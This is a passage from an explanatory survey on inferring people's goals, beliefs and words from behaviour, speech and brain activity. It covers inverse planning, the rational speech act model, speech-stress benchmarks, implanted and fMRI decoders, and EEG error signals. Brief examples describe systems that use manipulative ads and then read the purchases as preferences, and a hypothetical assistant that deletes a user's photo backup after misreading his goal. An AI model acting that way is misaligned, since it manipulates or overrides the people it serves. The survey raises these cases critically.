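| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
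| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, so that result alone doesn't show that people reason about minds. The stronger evidence is that one full model did well on all three tasks, while the researchers had to fit ten separate weights to the motion cues for the first experiment and another 48 for the second.

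The correlations measure how closely the model reproduces people's guesses about the student's desires. They can't measure whether those guesses are correct, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no favourite truck. If people share a mistaken habit of interpretation, a model with a perfect score would reproduce their mistakes. The researchers also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent.

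### From actions to words

Choosing a word is also an action, and an observer can work backwards from it in the same way. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) proposed a three-step model of this kind, which became known as the rational speech act model.

1. An imaginary literal listener knows only what the words mean, and divides the probability among all the situations in which they are true.
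2. A speaker who knows the situation chooses among the available words, favouring those that would lead the literal listener to the truth.
3. The real listener hears the words and uses Bayes' rule to work out which situation would have led such a speaker to choose them.

Schwarz uses exam results to set up the textbook case in *RSA models of scalar implicature*. A speaker can say that all, some or none of the students passed. "Some passed" is literally true even if all of them did, but listeners normally conclude that somebody failed.

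The model reaches this conclusion from the meanings alone. We can ignore the case where nobody passed, since "some" would be false there. A literal listener who hears "some" gives "all passed" and "some but not all passed" a probability of 1/2 each. If she hears "all", she gives "all passed" a probability of 1. A speaker who knows that everyone passed can truthfully use either word, but "all" would lead the literal listener to give the truth a probability of 1, and "some" only 1/2. If he chooses words in proportion to these probabilities, he says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. A speaker who knows that only some passed can truthfully say only "some". The real listener, who thought the two situations equally likely beforehand, therefore expects to hear "some" with probability 1 if only some passed and 1/3 if everyone did. When she hears "some", she gives "not everyone passed"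 a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

The figure would be higher if speakers chose the more informative word more reliably. Squaring the numbers in the second step, for example, raises it to 5/6. The figure also depends on the prior. If everyone passes in nine exams out of ten, the same calculation gives only a 0.25 probability that somebody failed this one. Most people would surely take "some passed" as a sign that this exam was the exception, so the simple version of the model gives too much weight to what usually happens.

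The calculation also assumes that the speaker knows the results. Suppose there is only an even chance that he does, and if he doesn't, he has heard about a few passes and says "some" whatever the truth is. If everyone passed, he now says "some" with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. If somebody failed, he still says it with probability 1, so the listener's probability that somebody failed drops to 0.6. If he certainly doesn't know, it drops to 0.5, and she learns nothing from his choice of "some" over "all".

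In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested whether people consider what a speaker has seen when they interpret "some". Listeners knew how many of three objects the speaker had looked at, and divided $100 among the possible numbers of objects that had some property. They were less inclined to read "some" as "not all" when the speaker had seen only part of the set. *Modeling pragmatic inference* gives the example of a speaker who has looked at two apples out of three and says that some of the apples are red. Even if both were red, he couldn't say "all", so the third may well be red too. A listener therefore has to know what the speaker has seen before she can infer anything from what he left unsaid, and a chatbot often has no record of that.

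Frank and Goodman tested their model with shapes. In one example, a speaker can use only one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and he says "blue". If he had meant the circle, "circle" would have been clearer, so he probably meant the blue square. With equal priors, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online. Some chose words as speakers, others bet on what a speaker meant, and a third group supplied the priors. They reported that the model closely matched the bets.

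The model puts numbers on the kind of reasoning Grice described in words, but it needs a complete list of what the speaker could have said and another of what he could have meant. Each list has three items in the exam example, while neither has an obvious end when Nora says "It's cold in here".

### What a missing adjective reveals

In these examples, the listener knows at least roughly how much the speaker knows. In ordinary conversation, she often has to infer this too. If a friend asks for "the cup" when there are two in the kitchen, he probably hasn't noticed the second one. In *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021) studied how much people can learn about a speaker's knowledge from small choices of wording like this.

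Participants saw pairs of displays, each with a coloured shape in every corner. A speaker had described one shape in each display. Participants knew that he couldn't see one of the corners, and that it was the same corner in both displays, but not which one. They had to work out which shapes he meant and which corner he couldn't see.

Suppose the first display has triangles of different colours in its two top corners, and the speaker says just "the triangle". He probably can't see one of them, but it could be either. The second display has a red triangle at the top left and a yellow one at the bottom left, and he says "the yellow triangle". He probably wouldn't have mentioned the colour unless he could also see the red triangle. So he can see the top left corner, which means his blind spot is at the top right and he meant the top left triangle in the first display. The listener has worked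 out his meaning and his belief together, which is a small version of Davidson's problem. She can solve it because there are only four corners and she knows that exactly one is hidden.

In a study with 60 participants, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez found that their model's conclusions correlated with people's average answers at 0.95 for the blind spot and 0.99 for the shapes the speaker meant. A simpler model, which assumed only that speakers describe things they can see and ignored how they worded the description, also reached 0.99 on the shapes but only 0.56 on the blind spot. So a system could identify what a speaker is referring to almost exactly as people do while being much worse at working out what the speaker knows. The averages somewhat overstate how closely the main model matched individual participants, whose answers about the blind spot had an average correlation of 0.59 with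 its conclusions.

Some people say "the large square" even when there is only one square, so their adjectives are weak evidence. A second experiment, with 122 participants after exclusions, paired each participant with a speaker who had used between zero and three unnecessary adjectives in three earlier descriptions. If the speaker had used none, participants treated his next adjective as a clue and found the blind spot, but if he had used three, they could not tell where it was. Three descriptions were enough for participants to adjust to the speaker's habits, and the model adjusted in much the same way. In a third experiment, with 200 people and pictures of real objects, the correlation for what the speaker knew was again 0.95.

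The participants had plenty of time and were told to look for a blind spot. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez leave open whether people make such precise inferences during a conversation.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

Each of these models assumes that people choose fairly sensible ways to pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without this assumption, an observer can conclude almost nothing about what people want.

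In this model, a person has two components. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns these wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. Together they produce the person's policy, which is what she does in every situation. An observer can see only the policy.

Now reverse both components. The reversed person has the reward function −R, so she wants exactly what the original wanted to avoid. Her planner, −p, handles any set of wants as the original planner would handle the opposite set. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). Giving the reversed planner the reversed wants therefore produces

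−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

which is the original behaviour. Nora wants the window shut and goes about it sensibly. Anti-Nora wants it open and always does whatever serves that aim worst. Both say "It's cold in here", and both thank Tom for closing the window. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer can't help.

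Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations, which often makes learning possible in cases like this, fails to distinguish Nora from anti-Nora. Anyone would dismiss anti-Nora as needlessly complicated, but a computer program describing her is only a couple of minus signs longer than one describing Nora.

A preference for simplicity may even favour worse explanations, such as that Nora wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that at every moment she wants only to do whatever she is doing. Both can be written down almost as briefly as the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a real person has to include her biases, which take a lot of describing. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and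 Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments, that sensible accounts are more complex. They prove the result about reversed goals, assuming a reasonable programming language in which to measure simplicity.

The ambiguity doesn't affect prediction, since Nora and anti-Nora will do the same things. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to having two physical theories that always predict the same results, so either works equally well in practice. But the ambiguity matters as soon as a machine tries to help, because Nora wants the window shut and anti-Nora wants it open. The robot observer from Lipson's laboratory only had to predict, so it never faced this problem.

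Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example without perverse reasoning. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the unlikely pair. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

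Knowing the steps of Alice's reasoning would show which story is true, since she calculates from the cards in one and from Bob's manner in the other. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond behaviour, such as brain signals, though someone would still have to establish what the signals represented.

### Adding assumptions about people

People can judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They respond to their own result by saying that machines need some of these assumptions too. Davidson's principles of charity play a similar role for an interpreter, as does Tom's guess that someone who says she needs to wake up is more likely to want coffee.

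Tom can't distinguish Nora from anti-Nora by asking what she wants, because speaking is also behaviour and anti-Nora would give the same answer. Taking people at their word is usually a good assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

Engineers most commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they take better actions more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. But real mistakes tend to be systematic. If a man keeps putting off a dentist's appointment, a system that treats the delays as random errors will conclude that he doesn't want his tooth fixed. Researchers have therefore built particular biases into their models, such as people's tendency to give too much weight to the present. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*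 (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes an attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

No such model of people will be perfect, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked how much a small error in it matters. They first showed that it can matter a lot. For any set of observed actions that can vary continuously, like steering, they could construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by as little as they liked but whose goals the machine gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To do this, though, they had to make the person depart from the model at exactly the actions the machine observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

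Their good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that an option which has become less attractive as someone's goals shift in one direction doesn't become attractive again as they shift further. If a man already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make him choose vanilla. When the condition holds with strength c,

expected squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

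so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the goals. The condition can fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it does. In their tests, which used simulated biases and some real human play of a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the goals.

This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that there is one correct set of goals and that the data would reveal it to anyone with the right model of the person. They call this assumption "rather strong" and say they made it to isolate a different problem. Together, the two papers suggest that someone has to give the machine a roughly correct model of people, and that, under the stated condition, improving this model then makes the inferred goals steadily more accurate. The guarantee covers only the numbers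 that describe the goals. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments a small error in those numbers can have large effects when the machine acts on them.

Behaviour is worse evidence of a person's goals when the observer has influenced it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that they really like the products. An assistant that suggests purchases and learns its owner's goals from what he buys could make the same mistake.

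### When the machine divides up the world differently

A machine can also understand someone's reasoning fairly well but misjudge their goal because it describes the situation in terms the person isn't using. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows what a bike lane is might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

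In their main example, another Alice is looking for coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building. She thinks of buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine with a correct map showing that she could reach both places infers that she prefers fast food.

In the food-truck model, the student could be wrong about which truck was in which spot, but he and the observer shared the same list of possibilities. Alice's picture of the city, however, includes no walkable buildings. Rane and colleagues therefore have the machine jointly infer the person's goals and the simplified version of the world she is planning in. In simulated mazes, a goals-only model confidently inferred that the walker preferred the destination she visited most. The joint model correctly inferred that she preferred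 the other one, even though she had reached it in only one maze out of three. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to the joint model's than to the goals-only model's.

Ordinary software creates many cases like Alice's. A man deletes photographs from his phone to free up space. He thinks of the phone and his online account as separate places, so he doesn't realise that this also deletes the photographs from the account. An assistant that treats the two as one collection could infer that he wants to get rid of the pictures, and then empty the backup as well.

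### Joining language models to inverse planning

The models described so far depend on a researcher listing the possible goals, beliefs and actions by hand. Language models can process ordinary sentences and suggest what a person might do next in situations nobody has listed, so several groups have tried to combine the two kinds of model. AutoToM, listed in the bibliography of the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), is designed to automate both the inverse planning and the choice of which mental states to include.

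*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a system that lets a robot infer what a person is trying to build when the two see the construction from different sides. For each possible target, a language model predicts what someone with that target would do, given how the construction looks from the person's side. The system then uses the language model again to compare these predictions with what the person has actually done. It turns the comparisons into a probability for each target, and uses these probabilities to plan the robot's actions and handle conversation.

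This is the calculation Tom made about the jars, with the language model supplying the likelihoods. The normative assumptions come from the model's training, which includes many examples of people explaining one another's behaviour. These examples are probably a better source than an engineer's guess, and they make anti-Nora an unlikely conclusion. But they describe people in general, so the model can be wrong about a particular person who drinks tea to wake up. The robot also chooses from a given set of targets, so if the person is building something else, none of the probabilities will be right.

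There is little evidence from everyday use. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) reports that recent systems in which language models track beliefs or infer goals while working with others "remain confined to game-like or synthetic settings". It also cites a study in which recommendations that considered customers' mental states increased customers' trust, but people can trust a recommendation based on a wrong guess about what they want.

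## Detecting words in sound and in brain activity

The rational speech act model and related models are given the speaker's words. But a person talking to a phone provides only sound, and a person who cannot speak because of paralysis may provide only brain activity. Engineers have built systems that recover words from sound and from brain activity, and they judge these systems mainly by counting the wrong words.

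### What a perfect transcript leaves out

The usual measure is the word error rate. Engineers compare a system's transcript with what the person actually said, and count the words that the system substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words the person said (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) gives the example "I didn't say she stole the money". If a system writes "did" for "didn't", it gets one word in seven wrong, an error rate of about 14%, and turns a denial into an admission. Inserting "that" after "say" produces the same error rate but doesn't change the meaning.

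A system that gets all seven words right has an error rate of zero, but its transcript doesn't show what the speaker is denying. If he stresses "I", somebody else may have accused her. If he stresses "say", he may have only hinted at it. If he stresses "she", he was accusing another person. If he stresses "stole", perhaps she borrowed the money, and if he stresses "money", perhaps she stole something else.

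Listeners hear stress in a word's pitch, loudness, length and vowel quality, and an ordinary transcript records none of these. The simplest voice assistants transcribe what the user says and pass the text to a language model, which receives the words without the stress, much as someone reading an email does.

People tend to overestimate how well their sarcasm comes across in email. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments on this overconfidence. In one, some participants emailed a partner a mixture of sarcastic and serious statements, and others conveyed theirs by voice. The email senders expected their partners to tell the two kinds apart about 78% of the time, but the partners were right only 56% of the time, when chance was 50%. Partners who heard the statements were right roughly three-quarters of the time. Kruger and colleagues attribute the senders' mistake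 to egocentrism. A writer who intends to be sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm as she types, and finds it hard to imagine reading the sentence without it.

Someone typing to a chatbot probably makes the same mistake. The experiment also suggests that researchers need to give people the same evidence as a machine before concluding that the machine is poor at recognizing sarcasm. If a system reads only a transcript and takes a sarcastic remark literally, many people might have done so too.

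### Speech models and the stressed word

Developers have since built models that process the sound itself, including the stress. To test whether these models use the stress, Yosha and colleagues collected sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed, and had a professional actor record each one in at least two ways. For each recording, a model had to choose between two possible meanings, so guessing would be right half the time. People took the same test on 100 of the recordings.

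| What the listener received | Listener | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | People | 92.6% |
| Sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% |
| Sound | gpt-4o-audio | 68.8% |
| Sound | Qwen2Audio | 53.2% |
| Sound | Qwen2Audio after extra training on stress | 86.2% |
| Text from a separate stress detector | gpt-4o | 83.4% |
| Correct text with the stressed words marked | gpt-4o | 86.2% |

Five of the eight existing speech models scored between 49% and 57%, little better than guessing. But gpt-4o did well when it received the text with the stress marked, scoring about 17 points higher than the version that received audio. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the models' main difficulty was detecting which word the actor had stressed, and that they were much better at working out what the stress implied. Results from a second task support this. When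 Yosha and colleagues gave speech models the correct transcript and asked only which words were stressed, the best existing model scored 48.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed words and false alarms.

The extra training used about 17,000 artificial recordings, which the researchers generated with a language model and a speech synthesiser. It raised Qwen2Audio's score on a real actor's voice from near chance to within a few points of the human score. The earlier failure therefore seems to have come from a gap in the training data, which developers can fill. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may already do better.

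The actor knew which meaning to convey before speaking, so the correct answers didn't depend on what listeners inferred. Yosha and colleagues also ran the test on existing recordings of four other speakers. Annotators had listened to these recordings and then written down what they thought each speaker had intended, so a model could score well by agreeing with the annotators even where they had misunderstood the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.7% on these recordings, and people scored 89.6%.

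Both sets make the task easier than ordinary listening, because in conversation nobody supplies two candidate meanings and speakers don't stress words as carefully as an actor does. The test also covers only stress, which is one part of tone. For the second set, the researchers chose recordings in a neutral voice to exclude emotion. A model that interpreted every stressed word correctly might still take a sarcastic "lovely weather" as praise.

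### From electrodes to words

Speech recognition needs a voice, which some people lose to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The parts of their brain that prepare speech can still work. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four such people in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. Three had ALS, one of whom could move only his eyes. The fourth had had a stroke about 19 years before she joined the trial.

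An implanted speech decoder works in four steps.

1. Surgeons place small grids of electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, in areas that are active during speech. Each grid in this study had 64 electrodes.
2. Every 10 or 20 thousandths of a second, a computer measures how strongly the nerve cells near each electrode are firing.
3. A neural network turns the pattern of firing into probabilities for phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "cold" and "gold". The researchers train this network on recordings made while the person speaks, or tries to speak, sentences that the researchers already know.
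4. A language model combines the phoneme probabilities with the probability of different sequences of words, and the decoder outputs the best overall match. The large-vocabulary model that Kunz and colleagues describe is far simpler than a chatbot and judges each word by the four before it.

The fourth step can reverse the network's ranking of words. Suppose Nora is using such a decoder and silently says "It's cold in here", but the signal is noisy, and the network rates "gold" twice as likely as "cold". If the language model rates "cold" fifty times as likely as "gold" in that sentence, the decoder will favour "cold" by 25 to 1. This correction will usually be right. But if Nora were visiting a bullion vault and had said "It's gold in here", the decoder would still print "It's cold in here", and nobody reading that fluent sentence could tell that she hadn't said it.

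Earlier decoders required users to try to speak aloud, which is tiring. Kunz and colleagues tested whether a decoder could instead use inner speech, in which the person imagines speaking without trying to move. They began with seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For one woman, a simple classifier identified 72.6% of the words she imagined saying, compared with 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud. The pattern of neural firing for imagined words was similar to that for attempted words, but weaker.

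Three of the participants then used a decoder for whole sentences in real time, silently repeating each sentence they were shown at their own pace. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The often-quoted accuracy of 74% is the best result with the larger vocabulary. Even so, all three preferred inner speech because it took less effort and made them look less strained.

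A decoder like this has the same limits as a transcript. It could print "I didn't say she stole the money" correctly without recording which word the user stressed in her head.

### Silent words that nobody asked for

Potential users worry that these implants will pick up private thoughts. The worry is reasonable, because the same small areas of motor cortex responded when participants tried to speak, imagined speaking, listened to someone else or read silently. For the woman who had had the stroke, the classifier identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80.0% of the words she tried to say. A word detected in this part of the brain may therefore be one that the person is thinking or hearing rather than trying to say.

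Kunz and colleagues looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. In one task, a participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could tell from her brain activity which arrows she was remembering. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised similar movements from a line drawing. The natural explanation is that she was silently repeating "up, right, up". The signal also grew stronger when they told her to remember the arrows as words rather than as a picture, which supports this explanation. A second participant showed a weaker version of the effect.

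In another task, two participants counted the shapes of a particular kind and colour in a grid. Nobody told them to count in words. The researchers restricted the decoder to number words and made it decode each number separately, so that it couldn't complete the sequence "one, two, three" just because numbers usually come in that order. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during each trial. This is good evidence that both participants were counting silently, but the decoder was far from reading out the count. With its ordinary large vocabulary, it produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other, though it produced almost none while they silently repeated unrelated sentences.

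The decoder did worst when participants were thinking freely, such as when Kunz and colleagues asked them to think about a favourite film quotation or to clear their minds. It produced more words when the prompt called for verbal thoughts, but most of its sentences were gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish these phrases because they couldn't tell whether the phrases matched what anyone had been thinking. They also point out that people differ in how much they think in words.

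They tested two ways to keep private words from being decoded. One relies on a difference in neural firing between trying to speak and only imagining it, which they call the "motor-intent" dimension. This difference appeared even in the man who could move only his eyes. They trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence, and in tests on recorded data it ignored nearly all inner speech while decoding attempted speech as well as before. The word "intent" could mislead, because the signal shows only whether someone is trying to speak, while the sense of intention that matters to Bratman is what a person is committed to doing.

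The other method is a silent password. The decoder stays locked until the user says a chosen keyword in her head. In real-time tests with one participant, it responded correctly 98.75% of the time, equivalent to one mistake in 80 trials. Unlike the other brain signals, the password shows whether the user means her silent words for anyone else. This works because she and the designers have agreed in advance what the password means, much as passengers and conductors agree on what three rings of a bus bell mean.

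### Proposing sentences and checking them against a brain scan

Recordings from outside the skull give a decoder much poorer signals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls over about ten seconds after nerve cells fire. A speaker can say more than twenty words in that time, so researchers cannot match each word to a separate moment in the recording.

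Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, got round this by working backwards. Each of their three main participants first listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. From these recordings, a computer model learned to predict how that person's brain would respond to any given stretch of language. To decode a new recording, the system repeated a cycle:

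1. A language model proposes several ways in which the text so far could continue.
2. The model of the person's brain predicts the response that each continuation would produce.
3. The system compares these predictions with the actual scan, keeps the candidates that fit best, and returns to the first step.

This is Bayes' rule again, with sentences in place of goals:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

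The brain model supplies the first term on the right, and the language model in effect supplies the second by selecting the candidate sentences. The language model influences the result more here than in the implanted decoder because the scan narrows the possibilities less.

The method produces paraphrases. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It got the topic right, but it changed "I" to "she" and added that she hadn't started learning. Even an exact copy of the sentence would not have shown whether the speaker was, say, declining to drive.

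The decoder also recovered the gist of some stories that participants told themselves silently, though less well. The decoder needed their cooperation. A decoder trained on one person did barely better than chance on another, and participants could spoil the decoding by doing another mental task, such as silently naming animals.

Faster scanners have since allowed researchers to decode individual letters from outside the skull. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy and colleagues, 2025), 35 volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. The system got 32% of the characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best participants. It got 67% wrong with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and is much cheaper and more portable. These figures count characters, so they aren't comparable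 with word error rates. The errors suggest that the system relied largely on signals from finger movement, which would be absent in someone who was only thinking.

### What it would take to read a mind from the brain

Journalists often call such systems mind-reading. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, tried to define the term precisely. They argue that mind-reading fascinates people because it promises knowledge of someone's thoughts without the speech, writing or signing that people normally need, and they base four conditions on this. The researchers must discover mental content, meaning what the person is perceiving or thinking about. They must do so by predicting some feature of the experiment, such as which picture the person is seeing. The person must not deliberately produce words or other conventional symbols during the test. The algorithm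 that makes the prediction must receive only brain data, and not, for example, the person's face or how quickly she presses a button.

The third condition excludes some surprising cases. Rathkopf and colleagues imagine a paralysed patient who agrees with her doctor to count backwards for "yes" and picture a calm lake for "no". The doctor learns her answer from her brain activity, but only because she is telling him in a code they share. They would also exclude a device that picked up the brain's commands to the speech muscles, provided the person controlled those commands. The sentences that participants deliberately repeated for Kunz and colleagues are excluded on the same grounds, since the implant gave those participants a new way to speak.

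The silent counting is harder to judge, because the participants were producing number words but not in order to be decoded. The stories that Tang's participants heard pass easily, because the listeners produced no symbols. The stories they told themselves probably fail, although most people would find decoding those more impressive.

Rathkopf and colleagues conclude that simple mind-reading had already been going on for twenty years. Their test case is an experiment in which people look at pictures of faces and houses, and a computer works out from brain scans which kind they are seeing. Frank Tong and Michael Pratte had called such experiments mere "brain reading". They wanted the decoded information to be fundamentally private, and to be something an observer couldn't get by glancing at the picture. Rathkopf and colleagues reply that nobody could check a prediction about something fundamentally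 private, and that there is no principled line between thoughts that are easy to guess from the picture and thoughts that are hard.

They are right that there is no sharp line, but the glance still matters to anyone who wants to use such a system. If Tom can see that Nora is looking at a house, he needs a scanner only for what he can't see, such as whether she is planning to buy it. Rathkopf and colleagues allow for this by grading experiments on four scales as well as setting conditions.

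Decoders can be compared by how finely they distinguish between thoughts. One with a vocabulary of 125,000 words makes much finer distinctions than one that separates faces from houses, but someone looking at a chair can always have a more detailed thought than the experiment allows for. She might think that it's a chair, that it's a Barcelona chair, or that Mies van der Rohe designed it in 1929. Decoders can also be compared by how well they handle tests that differ from their training. New sentences are a harder test than familiar ones, and a new person's brain is harder still, as Tang's results confirm.

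A third scale measures how independent the decoded thought is of what the experimenters showed the person. The more independent the thought, the harder it is for researchers to check whether they have decoded it correctly. Kunz and colleagues faced this problem when they decided not to publish phrases from free thinking. Rathkopf and colleagues describe a study that avoided it. Participants wore cameras that photographed their daily lives for three weeks. Later, in a scanner, they looked at their own photographs and other people's, and a decoder could distinguish the two almost perfectly. The researchers knew from the cameras which photographs were whose, so they didn't have to ask the participants.

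The last scale is independence from background knowledge. A psychic who asks a client "Who is John?" will often impress, because most people know a John. Rathkopf and colleagues suspect that some decoders benefit from a similar trick. One system identified what people were seeing in films partly by using a dictionary's information about how categories are related, such as that a station wagon is a kind of car. They count this reliance on the dictionary against the system's proficiency but don't disqualify it. The language models in speech decoders should be judged the same way. They make the output more accurate on average, but a reader can't tell from a decoded sentence which words came from the person's brain and which the model supplied because they were likely.

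Even a decoder at the top of all four scales might recover only the content of a thought, and not whether the person believes it, wants it, intends it or is just remembering a line from a song. If the man who has given up smoking had decided to give in, a decoder might print "I'll have a cigarette" from his brain activity. It would print the same words if he were imagining what he would have said a year ago, or reading them on a poster, since the motor cortex responds to silent reading too. A decoder of inner speech would also miss an intention that the person never puts into words, as when Tom gets up and closes the window without saying anything to himself.

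Brain recordings might still be able to reveal an intention. Rathkopf and colleagues suggest that researchers could decode whether someone is searching a picture for dogs or for trees, which is closer to a goal than to a sentence. But the experimenters would have assigned that goal from a list of two.

### Detecting "That's not what I meant"

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia have tried to use brain signals to correct an AI's guess about a person's goal. They described their system, Neural Value Alignment, in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August 2026. As in inverse planning, the difficulty is that someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone else, and someone who is thirsty may reach for a cup or a bottle.

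The system looks for two kinds of surprise. A reward prediction error occurs when an outcome differs from the one a person wanted or expected, which the researchers treat as a sign that the AI has the wrong goal. A state prediction error occurs when an intermediate step is unexpected, which they treat as a sign that the AI has the right goal but the wrong method. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* illustrates the difference with a household robot whose owner asks for something to drink. If she wants water and the robot brings coffee, it has the wrong goal. If it goes to the kitchen to fill a glass when there is a bottle beside her, it has the right goal but she expected a different method.

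The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. According to KAIST, the recordings differed depending on whether the AI had misunderstood the goal or chosen an unexpected method, and differed again when it had done both. The team trained a neural network to tell these responses apart, then designed an algorithm that uses its output. The AI keeps the goal and changes its approach if the network detects a response to the wrong method, but searches for a different goal if it detects a response to the wrong goal.

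The team demonstrated the second half of this in simulation. When a simulated person's goal suddenly changed, an AI that used both signals adapted faster than AIs that used only one signal or only behaviour. It also coped better than existing methods when some of the feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement doesn't say how many people took part or how often the network classified their responses correctly, and the system's usefulness depends heavily on that accuracy. New Atlas also notes that EEG signals are noisy and hard to record outside a laboratory, and that nobody has yet shown a robot correcting itself this way in a home.

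A signal that separates a wrong goal from a wrong method is more useful than one that shows only that something is wrong, because the robot learns which part of its guess to revise. But a wrong-goal signal doesn't identify the right goal. Suppose the robot treats water, coffee, tea and juice as equally likely, and it brings coffee. A perfectly reliable signal rules out coffee and leaves the other three equally likely, so the next guess will be wrong two times out of three. With a hundred equally likely possibilities, it would be wrong 98 times out of 99. The owner could remove the need for further guesses by saying "No, water".

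Real signals also contain mistakes. Suppose the robot's owner usually drinks coffee, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 for coffee and 0.1 for each of the three other drinks. Suppose too that the detector reports a wrong goal 80% of the time when the goal is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right. After a wrong-goal report, the probability of coffee falls to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37, and the probability of each other drink rises to about 0.21. Coffee is still the most likely drink, even though the owner has just rejected it.

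Two further problems would remain even with perfect detection. First, a person can be surprised without disapproving. If the robot goes to the kitchen because the bottle beside its owner is empty, she may be surprised at first and then pleased. Second, she may have had no particular drink in mind when she asked, like Nora with her unspecified contribution to Tom's party. If she decides against coffee only when she smells it, the signal reflects a preference she has just formed, and the robot did not misunderstand her request.

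*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses brain signals of this kind to train a machine. A decoder uses EEG to estimate the probability that an observer would see the machine's current action as a mistake. The system converts this probability into a reward and adds it to the reward for completing an object-handling task. The machine succeeded 22% of the time without the brain signal, 37% when the signal had a moderate weight, and 14% when it had a higher weight. Results varied so much that the exact ranking is uncertain, but more brain feedback clearly wasn't always better. The signal indicates only that a movement looked wrong, so the machine still has to find a better one by trial and error.

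An average improvement can also hide individual decisions that got worse. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) proposes measuring the value of EEG separately for each prediction. Suppose a robot's camera system gives a probability of 0.9 to the object a person wants, and adding EEG lowers this to 0.6. Both versions pick the right object, so a count of correct answers would show no difference, but the EEG has made the prediction worse. The paper also compares each result with the system's prediction from shuffled EEG, which doesn't match the moment being predicted. If the correct recording does no better than the shuffled one, the EEG has contributed nothing specific to that prediction. The same comparison would be useful for sentence decoders, because a good language model can produce a fluent sentence even from the wrong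 recording.

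## Written tests of tracking other people's beliefs

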